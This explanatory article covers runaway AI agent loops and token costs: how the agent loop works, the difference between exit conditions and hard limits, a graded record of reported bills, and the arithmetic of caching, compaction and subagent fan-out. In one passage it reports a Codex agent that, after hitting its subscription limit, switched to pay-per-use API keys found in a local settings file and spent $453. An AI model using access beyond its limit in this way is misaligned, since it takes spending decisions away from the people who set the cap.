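# Runaway loops, token burn and unbounded resource consumption by AI agents

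## What a runaway agent is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent continues by itself until it finishes or something stops it. A runaway run keeps consuming resources without making progress on its task, and has nothing in place to end it. Developers also call this a runaway loop, or token burn when they are talking about the cost.

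Ordinary programs can also loop forever, but the loop mostly ties up the processor of the machine it runs on, and the owner can usually kill it from the keyboard. An agent's loop has effects well beyond one machine, because the agent typically sends a paid request to a language model on every pass and may search the web, run commands or call other companies' services between requests.

### The agent loop

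Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request to run a function with particular arguments, such as "read this file". The ordinary code around the model, called the harness, runs the function, adds the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each response from the model is either another tool call or a final message to the user, and the harness keeps going as long as the model keeps making tool calls.

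Anthropic works through a small case in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same loop as its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test here is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should.)

1. The model requests a command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
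2. With the failures now in its input, the model asks to read auth.ts and the file that holds the tests. The harness returns the contents of both.
3. The model requests a change to auth.ts and then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug. This response contains no tool call, so the harness ends the run.

The harness did not fix the number of steps at four. If the second test run had shown a new failure, the model could have requested another edit and another run, and so on. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent. Anthropic's guide recommends agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps is difficult or impossible to predict.

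Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. Companies that sell access to models normally bill by the token for both input and output, which is a form of usage-based billing. The harness can calculate the exact price of a call only after the response arrives, because the response includes the token count.

The context is all the text given to the model in one call. It consists of the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, and the history with all its tool results. In the example, the context for the fourth call contains the original failures, the full text of both files, the edit and the second test report. Every model has a maximum context size, called its context window, and Bolin points out that an agent could fill it by making hundreds of tool calls for a single user request. Harnesses deal with this by replacing older history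 with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary leaves out detail, and Anthropic warns that it may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation.

An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* defines subagents as separate agent instances that the main agent can start for focused subtasks. Each subagent has its own context and returns only its final response, so the main agent's history stays short. The customer still pays for every token the subagent uses.

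### No progress and no limit

A run can end through an exit condition or through a hard limit, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

An exit condition is a test that ends a run when the task counts as done. Codex and Claude Code both end a run when the model's latest response contains no tool call, so this exit depends on the model's output. A hard limit is a cap on steps, time, tokens or money that code outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers cap turns (passes through the loop) and dollars. If the developer sets neither cap, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own, which Anthropic considers fine for well-scoped tasks but risky for open-ended prompts such as "improve this codebase". An alert that spending has passed a threshold is not a hard limit, because it doesn't stop the run.

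Suppose the tests in the example fail for a reason unrelated to auth.ts, perhaps because they need a database that isn't running. The agent edits the file, runs the tests, gets the same three failures and edits the file again. With a cap of twenty turns, the run stops with an error after the owner has paid for twenty wasted turns.

Suppose instead that the bug is in auth.ts and the developer set no cap. The run ends after four turns and the missing cap makes no difference. The same is true of any run that succeeds, so a developer who tries the agent on a few solvable tasks will probably not notice that the cap is missing.

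The harm arises when an agent has a task it cannot complete and nothing outside the model will end the attempt. The model may still give up and write a final message, but the owner has no guarantee that this will happen on the next turn rather than the ten-thousandth. The size of the limit also matters, because a hard cap of $10,000 does little to protect someone who expected to spend $10.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a search for missing limits in the code of several thousand agent projects, gives the closest thing to a formal definition in the research literature. It defines an "infinite agentic loop" as a structural failure in which a feedback path through an agent's program repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions "without an effective stopping bound". State-growing actions add to something the program carries from one pass to the next, such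 as the message history. The paper does not count an exit that depends on the model's output as a bound, so "infinite" here means that nothing guarantees an end.

This definition concerns a program's structure, which Hou and colleagues examine without running the code. They exclude "purely semantic no-progress behavior", which nobody could find by reading the code. An agent with a cap of 500 steps that spends all 500 rewording one fruitless search falls outside their scope, even though its owner pays for 500 useless steps. A program can also contain an infinite agentic loop and still finish its task every time anyone uses it. A runaway is an event in a particular run, and it requires both the structural gap and a task that has stopped making progress.

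### Repetition, stagnation, multiplication and heavy use

People use "loop" for several situations that have little in common except a large token count. Separating them helps because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

The simplest form is exact repetition. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with identical arguments and gets the same result. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid was supposed to find an unvisited server, mark it as visited and move on. It ran the same search three times without marking the server, so it got the same coordinates each time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports a similar case, in which agents repeatedly tried to read a file that did not exist. Requiring the same result excludes repeated calls that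 give the agent new information. An agent that checks every minute whether a long computation has finished makes identical calls, but a call that returns something new is not a looping action.

Looping actions are associated with failure. Chen and colleagues compared runs of six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemini families on tasks that require many tool calls, with older history summarised to save space. On average, 59.5% of runs with at least one looping action failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without any. The loops may not have caused the failures, since a hard task could plausibly produce both. About four in ten looping runs still succeeded. A few repeated calls are a common inefficiency, and most never turn into a runaway run.

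Varied activity without progress is harder to recognise. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate the successful runs of a larger one, GPT-4.1, and found that the small models tended to get stuck. One agent looking for a fact on the web kept issuing very similar searches although the earlier ones had failed. To measure this, they compared the wording of each step with every earlier step of the same run and kept the highest overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the small models the figure came close to 0.9 in places, meaning the steps were near copies, which a check for identical calls would miss. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the gap to GPT-4.1 widened as they got smaller. The result therefore shows what stagnation looks like, but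 is much weaker evidence of how often a leading model falls into it.

An agent can fail to make progress without repeating itself, so overlap in wording is only an indirect sign that it is stuck. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that cycle through a small set of actions, none of which improves the state of the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which an agent pursues a temporary subgoal at the expense of the task. Each action may look reasonable on its own. A typical case is a checking agent that keeps rejecting work that already meets the requirements, so another agent keeps redoing it. Anthropic saw a simpler case in early tests of its research system. Its engineers recall agents "scouring the web endlessly for nonexistent sources", in a passage quoted on the blog of Willison,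 a programmer who writes about language models. Such an agent can phrase every query differently and read a new page each time, and it will continue indefinitely if it stops only when it finds the source.

Multiplication is a different problem, because each individual run may work properly. The same passage mentions agents that started 50 subagents for simple queries. Each subagent could finish its work on time, and the total would still be far too much for the question. Capping the steps of each agent does not help, since it does not limit the number of agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, limits each agent to five active children by default to prevent what its documentation calls "runaway fan-out", and it also limits how many generations deep the tree can go. Both limits are necessary, because if every agent started five others, three generations would add 155 agents to the original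 one. Jobs that are not agents can cause the same problem. For example, an agent that rents cloud machines can finish normally and leave them running.

Finally, some heavy token use is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, recommends thinking of coding agents as "brute force tools" for finding solutions, and brute force uses many tokens even when it works as intended. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* relays Anthropic's estimate that agents use about four times as many tokens as chat. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. On its internal research evaluation, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the result is enough to show why someone might knowingly pay for a very large run.

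The bill alone is not enough to tell these situations apart. Ten million tokens could come from one agent repeatedly trying to read a missing file, fifty agents working on a trivial question, or a job that gave a team exactly what it wanted at a price it disliked. Telling which one happened requires checking the record of actions to see whether the later ones brought the task closer to completion. Even then, the answer is sometimes unclear. If a user tells an agent to improve a codebase and leaves it running overnight, reasonable people may disagree about when the improvements stopped being worth the money.

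### What a runaway run damages

The harm that gets the most attention is financial. Under usage-based billing, charges can keep growing for as long as the agent runs. Tool calls can add to the cost of the model itself, for example by using a paid search service or starting a rented machine.

A runaway agent can also use up the customer's rate limit, which is the service's cap on requests or tokens in a given period. Other programs that depend on the same account then slow down or stop, even if they were working properly. If the traffic looks like abuse, the provider may suspend the account. Hou and colleagues list exhausted rate limits on outside tools among the possible effects of the loops they found.

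The third harm is to the services the agent uses. A model processing useless requests has less capacity for other users, which Hou and colleagues class as denial of service. An agent that queries a website or database without pause can have the same effect, and the operator of that service may have no connection to the agent or its owner.

Runaway agents can also lose work, and the caps meant to stop them can contribute to the loss. In Anthropic's toolkit, a run that reaches its cap on turns ends with an error and no final response. In the auth.ts example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent after it had read the files but before it changed anything, so the user would have paid for the run and still had three failing tests. A run without a cap can do more harm if its actions change things outside the conversation. An agent stuck on a step that writes to a database or opens a support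 ticket may repeat that action on every pass, and stopping the agent does not undo any of it.

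## The recorded bills and how well each is supported

Articles about runaway agents keep citing the same few bills, and the amounts are better known than the evidence for them. Some come from people who paid the money and published their billing data. Many circulate as retellings, often with details that earlier versions lack. For each bill, it helps to check separately whether anyone spent the money and whether a stuck agent caused the charge.

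### The accounting agent

In September 2026, Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* described a case from a new report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

The article gives the incident one sentence and calls it "one case study", which could mean a real client or an example that Mandiant's consultants made up to illustrate a risk. A real client is plausible, because Mandiant describes its clients' problems anonymously. For instance, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), the March edition of the same report, describes developers who stored chatbot histories in the browser, which left the data open to theft. But the September article discusses events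 from May, so it must draw on a later edition, and the March text can't show whether the incident was real.

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gave a much more detailed account five days later. In his version, the agent reconciled the ledger for a global financial-services provider and could write directly to the billing databases. It came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for a missing entry), the tool it called to format the record failed, and it kept trying to force a correction. Churchill attributes all this to the Mandiant report and writes that he added nothing. However, the only account of the incident he links to is Help Net Security's article, which mentions neither the null value nor the financial-services provider. He may well have read the report itself, but for now his account is the only support for the null value in his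 headline.

The figures are also a bit odd, as they work out at about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. That price is nearly twenty times the average of 17 cents a request that Tokita's *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill* gives for a large group of coding agents. An agent that waits for each answer before asking again would also struggle to make four model calls a second. The numbers could still be right if the agent sent many requests in parallel, or if it was calling something more expensive than a language model, such as a commercial data service. Help Net Security doesn't explain what the calls bought or how anyone noticed them.

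### Eleven days and $47,000

The story of the $47,000 loop began as a post on the blogging site Medium. Okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* identifies the engineer who shared it as Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's detailed summary, *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), attributes the system to a company called GetOnStack.

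Four agents built with LangChain, a toolkit for writing agents, helped users research market data. One agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification in return, and neither had a way to break the cycle. The exchange ran for eleven days before the team noticed. ZenML gives the spending as $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed repost in the first person, gives the same first and last figures and total of $47,000.

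Those four weeks add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 less than the headline $47,000. The dates don't fit well either, because the figures cover 28 days and the loop ran for eleven. If the loop filled the last eleven days, it fell entirely within the third and fourth weeks, which together cost $24,640. Even if it caused all of that spending, it would account for only a little over half of the $47,000. In that case, something else must also have raised spending sevenfold between the first and second weeks, before the loop began.

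Okodi attributes the gap to infrastructure and computing costs that the original post did not itemise, but gives no source for this. If that is right, the earlier, simpler system cost more than $21,000 in four weeks on top of its model calls. That would be surprisingly high, since ZenML reports that the proper infrastructure the team spent six weeks building after the incident cost around $800 a month to run before any agent did any work.

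Retellings have added details about what the agents were doing. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, notes that the Medium post mentions only "four LangChain agents" and that the news site Tech Startups gave them roles in November 2025: research, analysis, verification and summary. He then describes the analyser and the verifier as if the incident report had named them, and quotes a request to clarify "section 3.2". Okodi tells a similar story about a verification agent that keeps finding new faults, but admits that the roles are illustrative. Both writers say the team learned of the problem from an invoice, whereas ZenML reports only that the team identified and stopped the loop in the fourth week.

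Most of the people telling this story have something to sell. GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns its readers about the promotional tone and the lack of independent checks. Okodi is building a monitoring product, and Anhaia's article ends by promoting his book on agents. The loop is still plausible, since two agents could easily keep asking each other for clarification, but the reported cost is much more doubtful.

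The same sum also turns up in stories about different failures:

- TianPan.co's *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance* describes an agent that looked up company data to fill in customer records. When the data service had no match it returned an error, which the agent took as a reason to try again with slightly different parameters. It made 2.3 million calls, and the service charged $47,312.40, or about two cents a call. The author writes that the loop lasted six hours, and in the next sentence that it ran through the weekend until Sunday morning. The replies address him as Luis, and he names neither his employer nor the data service.
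- Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* has 23 Claude Code subagents reorganising a large codebase at an unnamed financial-services firm. They supposedly ran unattended over a weekend, and the team found a $47,000 bill for the previous 72 hours on the morning of April 1, 2026. That was a Wednesday, so the 72 hours would have included two full working days.
- DZone carried an article about an agent that fabricated $47,000 in expenses, which is not a runaway bill at all.

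It seems more likely that people or language models copied the number from one text to another than that four separate failures cost almost the same amount. Anyone counting incidents by searching for articles would count some of these stories several times and might include some events that never happened.

### A recursion in July 2025

freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, opens a tutorial on safe agent loops with the claim that a Claude Code recursion burned between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. It adds that there was no crash or error, and that the agents did what they were told because nobody had told them when to stop. The passage cites no source and doesn't identify the user, the task or how anyone discovered the loop.

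The range of $16,000 to $50,000 is a reason for caution, because someone with an invoice would have a single figure. It looks more like an estimate from token counts, perhaps by someone who didn't know the price or how much of the input qualified for a discount. The tutorial then places the four-agent loop "four months later", in November 2025, which is when Tech Startups wrote about it and not necessarily when it happened. If this is a mistake, it is a small one, but it gives some reason to doubt the date of the first story too.

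### Reports from people who paid

The best-documented bill is also one of the smallest. In July 2026 a Codex user posted *My codex session hit its subscription limit* on OpenAI's forum. When the subscription's allowance ran out, the agent wrote a program that called the models through the pay-per-use API, using keys from a settings file on the same machine. The calls cost $453 in one day.

The user checked the claim against billing data. OpenAI's dashboard listed the model under a name that appears only for pay-per-use traffic. The agent's program could also call Google's Gemini, and daily spending on the Gemini key jumped in the same period, but the Gemini share remained uncertain. The user also corrected an earlier mistake about time zones and reported that the data ruled out a suspected second incident. This report deserves more trust than most of the five-figure ones because people who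 embellish a story don't usually scale it back later.

The agent seems to have been continuing its work rather than looping. The case is still a useful warning about limits, because the cap stopped further use of the subscription but the agent had access to another way of paying.

A Reddit user called procrastinator_eng ran up a far larger bill, roughly $6,000, after setting Claude to repeat a task and forgetting about it. The task ran 46 times over 26 hours on Claude Opus 4.7. The bill also included a long analytics session that the user had left open. The user had checked Anthropic's dashboard, but it lagged by several days and showed only a fraction of the spending. They discovered the problem through an email about a usage limit.

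AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* adds that the task was to check for open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) every 30 minutes and summarise any activity. That schedule is roughly consistent with 46 runs in 26 hours, but the 26 hours fit less well with the article's claim that the developer started the loop before going to bed and found the damage the next morning.

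It isn't clear how much of the $6,000 came from the loop. The user writes that the 46th turn sent 800,000 tokens. If each run had made a single call of at most that size, the total would be under 37 million tokens, and $6,000 would mean more than $160 per million. Opus costs more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anhaia lists an input price of $3 per million, but not fifty times more. Either each run made many calls, which is likely if the agent was looking through several pull requests, or the analytics session accounted for most of the bill. Each run may also have worked as intended. A schedule like this has no point at which the task is finished, so it continues until someone remembers to stop it.

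Reports of agents that were plainly stuck are common on the support forums of coding tools, though they tend to give token counts instead of dollar amounts. Three come from users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, the agent read the same part of one file dozens or hundreds of times within minutes, until the user stopped it. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a user describes a loop of exploring and searching that consumed over 100 million tokens before it was stopped manually. Cursor's support staff refused a credit, saying that such charges are non-refundable even when a bug causes them.

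The third report, *WARNING*, describes 96 million tokens of "cache reads" over 28 hours of logs. A cache read is input that the provider has recently processed and can reuse at a lower price. The user concluded that the agent was stuck in a recursive loop. That may be right, but a healthy agent also resends its history with every call, so a large number of cache reads alone doesn't prove there was a loop.

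These large token counts correspond to fairly modest bills. At Anhaia's price for Sonnet 4.5, 100 million input tokens would cost $300, or less with caching, though that is still a lot to spend on an unsuccessful search.

Users of Google's coding tool Antigravity have made similar complaints. In *Antigravity went into a loop and wasted all the tokens I bought*, a user reported that a loop consumed almost all of the extra credits they had bought. Another user replied that the agent had used up a week's allowance by repeating the word "Done" until they pressed the stop button.

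*Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code* summarises a first-hand Hacker News post about a hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. If a hook starts a new copy of Claude Code, that copy triggers the same hook and starts another. Programmers call this a fork bomb. The user's script causes it, so it can happen without any mistake by the model.

### Large bills without a runaway

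Maxio's chief executive, Jenkins, told Fortune (2026) about spending that is sometimes grouped with runaway agents. He builds his own agents and was debugging a project with Claude from his phone over dinner. His prepaid balance refilled automatically by $1,000 whenever it ran out, and he didn't notice until he saw the total. Many of his staff need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had exempted himself. There is little reason to doubt the account, since he is named and describing his own spending, but he was directing the work himself. He blames the waste largely on his choice of model and on conversations that drifted. The automatic refill also removed a pause in which he might have reconsidered.

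Uber overspent on a far larger scale. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months. Cockroach Labs, a database company, quotes Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, saying that the budget he thought he would need "is blown away already". Cockroach Labs also reports that the share of Uber's 5,000 engineers using Claude Code rose from 32% to 84% between December 2025 and March 2026, and that the monthly cost per engineer was between $500 and $2,000. At those rates, 84% of the engineers, or 4,200 people, would cost between $2.1 million and $8.4 million a month. A budget that assumed much lower adoption could therefore run out early even if no agent got stuck in a loop.

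Use and waste were harder to tell apart at Meta. An employee ranked the company's 250 heaviest users of AI, and SemiAnalysis reports that colleagues competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do hours of research just to burn tokens. The top user consumed roughly 280 billion tokens in 30 days, 2,800 times as many as the 100-million-token loop in Cursor. Much of this usage was deliberately pointless, and a log of it could look very much like a runaway, even though the agents were doing what their owners wanted.

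Tokita's figures for OpenClaw cover an intentional run of 100 simultaneous Codex agents, which used 603 billion tokens in a month and cost $1,305,088.81, or about $43,500 a day. A fleet that size would reach $47,000 in little more than a day, so a five-figure runaway is possible even though the evidence for the well-known stories is in doubt.

The largest reported bill, $500 million for one month of Claude use at an unnamed company, is also among the hardest to assess. The story originated with the news site Axios. NoCode.tech retells it as a warning to people who build software with AI agents and mentions that Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, covered it in her newsletter. At Uber's upper figure of $2,000 per engineer, the bill would require 250,000 people. Few companies have that many employees using coding agents, so either individual use was far heavier or the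 number is wrong. NoCode.tech offers no evidence that an agent was stuck in a loop. Thieves can also run up a large bill on a customer's account. According to GajShield, a stolen key was used to consume about $600,000 worth of credits belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### What the record shows about frequency

The reports show that stuck agents waste money in ordinary use, and that this happens with more than one company's product. They can't show how often it happens, because forum posts don't include the total number of runs or how many became runaways. They also can't show which tools are worse. The three complaints about Cursor and one about Antigravity might only reflect how many people use each tool, or how readily those people post on forums.

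The publicly known cases are an unrepresentative sample. A developer who loses $20 to a loop probably won't report it. A bank that loses $50,000 has good reasons to keep quiet, though a company selling spending controls has a strong incentive to publicise such a loss. People on flat subscriptions may lose a week's allowance without receiving an extra bill, so their runaways don't appear in a list of costs. The unreported small losses probably make runaways look rarer than they are and the typical loss look larger. Repeated and embellished stories make expensive incidents look more common than they are.

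A better estimate would have to come from companies that run agents or sell access to models, because they hold the logs. They could take a random sample of runs, check how many stopped making progress, and record how much those runs spent afterwards. Even a search for repeated identical calls would give a lower bound. Counting refund requests would not give a lower bound, because many customers never ask and some mistake heavy use for a loop.

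The table grades the evidence for the cost separately from the evidence for a stuck agent. "Good" means billing data or a named person with direct knowledge supports the claim. "Fair" means the support is a plausible first-hand report or a second-hand report from a credible organisation. "Weak" means the account has no traceable source, contradicts itself or leaves a large part of the cost unexplained.

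| Case | Reported cost | Closest account | Evidence for the cost | Was an agent stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex switches to pay-per-use keys | $453 in a day | User's post with billing data, *My codex session hit its subscription limit* | Good | Apparently not; it worked past a limit |
| Maxio's chief executive | $1,000 per refill | His own account in Fortune | Good | No |
| Forgotten schedule and open session | About $6,000 | procrastinator_eng on Reddit | Fair; split between the two unclear | Probably not; the schedule had no end |
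| Search loop in Cursor | Over 100 million tokens | User's post in *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?* | Fair; no sum in dollars | Yes, by the user's account |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Help Net Security, citing Mandiant | Fair; possibly an illustration | Yes, if the case is real |
| Two agents asking for clarification | $47,000 | Kusireddy's post, summarised by ZenML | Weak; weekly figures reach $25,658 | Plausibly |
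| Customer-record agent | $47,312.40 | TianPan.co | Weak; contradictory duration | Yes, if the case is real |
| 23 unattended subagents | $47,000 | Septim Labs | Weak; dates do not fit | Unclear |
| Claude Code recursion, July 2025 | $16,000 to $50,000 | freeCodeCamp, with no source | Weak | Unknown |
| Uber's coding tools | Annual budget in four months | Technology chief, quoted by Cockroach Labs | Good | No sign of it |
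| OpenClaw's 100 agents | $1,305,088.81 in a month | Tokita | Fair | No sign of it |
| Unnamed company using Claude | $500 million in a month | Axios, retold by NoCode.tech | Weak | No sign of it |

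## How the cost of a run grows

A single call to a language model rarely costs much. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected logs of about 350,000 calls that 43 developers made through Claude Code and Codex, and the average call cost 11 cents at list prices. Large bills therefore come from many calls. In a long run, each call also tends to cost more than the one before it, because the harness resends the whole history with every call.

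### Why later steps cost more

Suppose a run starts with a context of S tokens (the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request) and every step adds d tokens, counting both the model's output and the tool's result. The first call reads S tokens, the second reads S + d, the third reads S + 2d, and so on. Over n steps, the model reads this many input tokens:

nS + d · n(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples the input.

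If S = 10,000 and d = 2,000, then after 200 steps the first term is 2 million tokens and the second is 39.8 million, for a total of 41.8 million. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, a model it recommends for long coding runs, at $4 per million input tokens. At that price, the input for 200 steps costs about $167. After 400 steps the total is 163.6 million tokens, or about $654. The first call costs 4 cents, the 200th costs $1.63 and the 400th costs $3.23. The context at the 400th call holds only 808,000 tokens, so nearly all of the 163.6 million are tokens the model had already processed in earlier calls.

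These values of S and d are fairly realistic for coding agents. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, when the context grew between steps, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. A run of 200 steps is much less typical, since only about one user request in a hundred led to more than 86 steps without further user input. The developers mostly logged their own research work, so other teams' figures may differ.

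In these logs, the median session cost $0.61, the average was $9.70, and one in a hundred cost $178 or more. Zhu and colleagues didn't separate useful sessions from stuck ones, so the $178 figure isn't an estimate of what a runaway costs. But because ordinary use produces sessions that cost hundreds of times more than the median, a runaway is harder to spot from its cost alone.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in a controlled test. The researchers gave eight models 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and ran each problem four times, using a harness that carried the full history forward unchanged. A task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mostly because of the repeated input. Resending a history that grows steadily gives quadratic growth, which is slower than the exponential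 growth the paper describes.

They also compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that none did. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved problems. The difference was under half a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight, so the gap may have changed. Still, an agent that doesn't recognise that a task is hopeless keeps adding steps late in the run, when each step costs more.

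Asking the agent for an estimate beforehand doesn't help much. When Bai and colleagues had each model inspect a problem and predict its own token use, the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. All eight models systematically underestimated their use, especially of input tokens.

### What caching saves

The $167 and $654 figures assume that the provider charges full price for all input. Most harnesses use caching, where the provider keeps its processed copy of the context and reuses it when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price to store it for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on the larger Fable 5.2. On Opus 5.5, five-minute storage costs $5 per million tokens and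 reading costs $0.20 per million.

In the 200-step example, the provider stores 408,000 tokens once, for about $2, and reads 41.4 million from the cache, for about $8. With caching, the input costs about $10 instead of $167, and a 400-step run costs about $37 instead of $654. Doubling the run still multiplies the cost by about three and a half. The exe.dev blog post *expensively quadratic* draws each call as a column whose area represents its price. The cache reads form a triangle whose area is the quadratic term.

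Measured costs follow the same pattern. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, history read from the cache made up 59.5% of the total cost, even though it cost about a tenth as much per token as new input. New input and cache writes made up 29.2%, and output 11.2%. Old history would probably make up a smaller share on Opus 5.5, which has a larger discount for cache reads.

The discount also depends on the agent making its next call before the stored copy expires. Zhu and colleagues found that calls began to miss the cache after pauses of more than five minutes, and that almost all missed it after an hour. Most of the long pauses came from people reading and thinking, but an agent can also cause them, for example by waiting for a slow build. At the 200th step of the example, reading the context from the cache costs about 8 cents, but storing it again after it expires costs $2.04. An agent that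 waited six minutes before every step could miss the five-minute cache each time. Its 200 steps would then cost $209, more than they would without caching.

### What compaction saves

Caching makes each repeated token cheaper, while compaction reduces the number of repeated tokens. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares a fixed context budget with a full history. If the harness limits the context to W tokens, n calls read at most nW tokens, which grows in proportion to n. If the harness instead keeps the full history and each call adds d tokens, the run reads d(n + 1)/(2W) times that maximum, ignoring the starting context. With d = 2,000 and W = 100,000, the full history takes about twice as many tokens at 200 calls and four times as many at 400.

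A real context rises and falls instead of staying at the budget. Suppose the harness compacts the history whenever the context reaches 100,000 tokens, leaving 10,000 tokens of instructions and a 10,000-token summary. The average call then reads somewhat less than 60,000 tokens. Including the calls that write the summaries, a run uses 11.8 million input tokens for 200 steps and 24.1 million for 400, so doubling the number of steps now roughly doubles the input tokens.

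| Input cost on Claude Opus 5.5 | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, full price | $167 | $654 |
| Full history, cached | $10 | $37 |
| Compaction, full price | $47 | $96 |
| Compaction, cached | $6 | $12 |

The last row counts the text that the model summarises at full price. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's context, uses the same convention. It also notes that a compaction threshold does not bound total token consumption, because it limits the size of each call, not the number of calls.

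Compaction removes a limit that would otherwise end a runaway loop by accident. Opus 5.5 has a context window of 1 million tokens. Without compaction, the example run would fill it at step 496, after about $1,000 of input at full price or $55 with caching, and the next call would not fit. With compaction and caching, the context window no longer stops the run, and every further thousand steps costs about $32.

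Compaction can also fail to save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. A summary that omits a failed attempt may lead the agent to repeat it. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, only 9.7% of sessions included any compaction.

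### When agents start other agents

Subagents can reduce the number of tokens a large task uses. Each one starts with a short context, so it avoids the later steps of a long run, which read the most tokens. With the same S and d, ten subagents taking 20 steps each read 5.8 million tokens in total, compared with 41.8 million for a single agent taking 200 steps. But the agents may create more work than the task needs.

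If every agent starts b subagents, and this continues for k generations below the original agent, the total number of agents is 1 + b + b² + … + bᵏ. For b greater than 1, this adds up to:

(bᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1)

For b = 5 and k = 3, the formula gives 156 agents. If each takes only 20 steps, together they read about 90 million tokens, which costs $362 at full price or about $54 with caching. Two more generations would bring the total to 3,906 agents and the cached cost to about $1,350. Costs can grow this way even if no agent runs for long or repeats itself. Automatic retries of failed calls would multiply the cost again.

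Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that, in the company's own data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The single-agent figure is far below the 1,200 times that Bai and colleagues found when they compared long coding tasks with a public collection of coding chats. Anthropic's data covered its own chats and agents. The ratio evidently depends heavily on which tasks and chats are compared, so neither number is a good general rule.

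Early versions of this system started 50 subagents for simple queries, and subagents sometimes duplicated each other's work. When given only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

Anthropic responded by putting rules about effort into the prompts. Simple fact-finding should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research could use more than ten subagents. The company reports that these rules help prevent the system from putting too much effort into simple queries. Because they are instructions to the model, they don't guarantee a limit on the number of agents in a run.

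Current coding agents enforce some limits in code. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code by default allows three generations of subagents below the main conversation and lets 20 subagents run at once. If the model tries to start another, the attempt fails and the model receives an error message with an instruction not to retry. Users can change both limits. The cap on simultaneous subagents doesn't apply in a high-effort mode called ultracode, and resuming a finished subagent can push the number running above 20.

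Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of subagents in a session, so the cap of 20 at a time limits the rate of spending but not the amount. If each subagent took 20 steps over ten minutes and the main agent replaced it as soon as it finished, the session would run 120 subagents an hour. With caching, their input would cost about $42 an hour, or about $2,000 over a 48-hour weekend.

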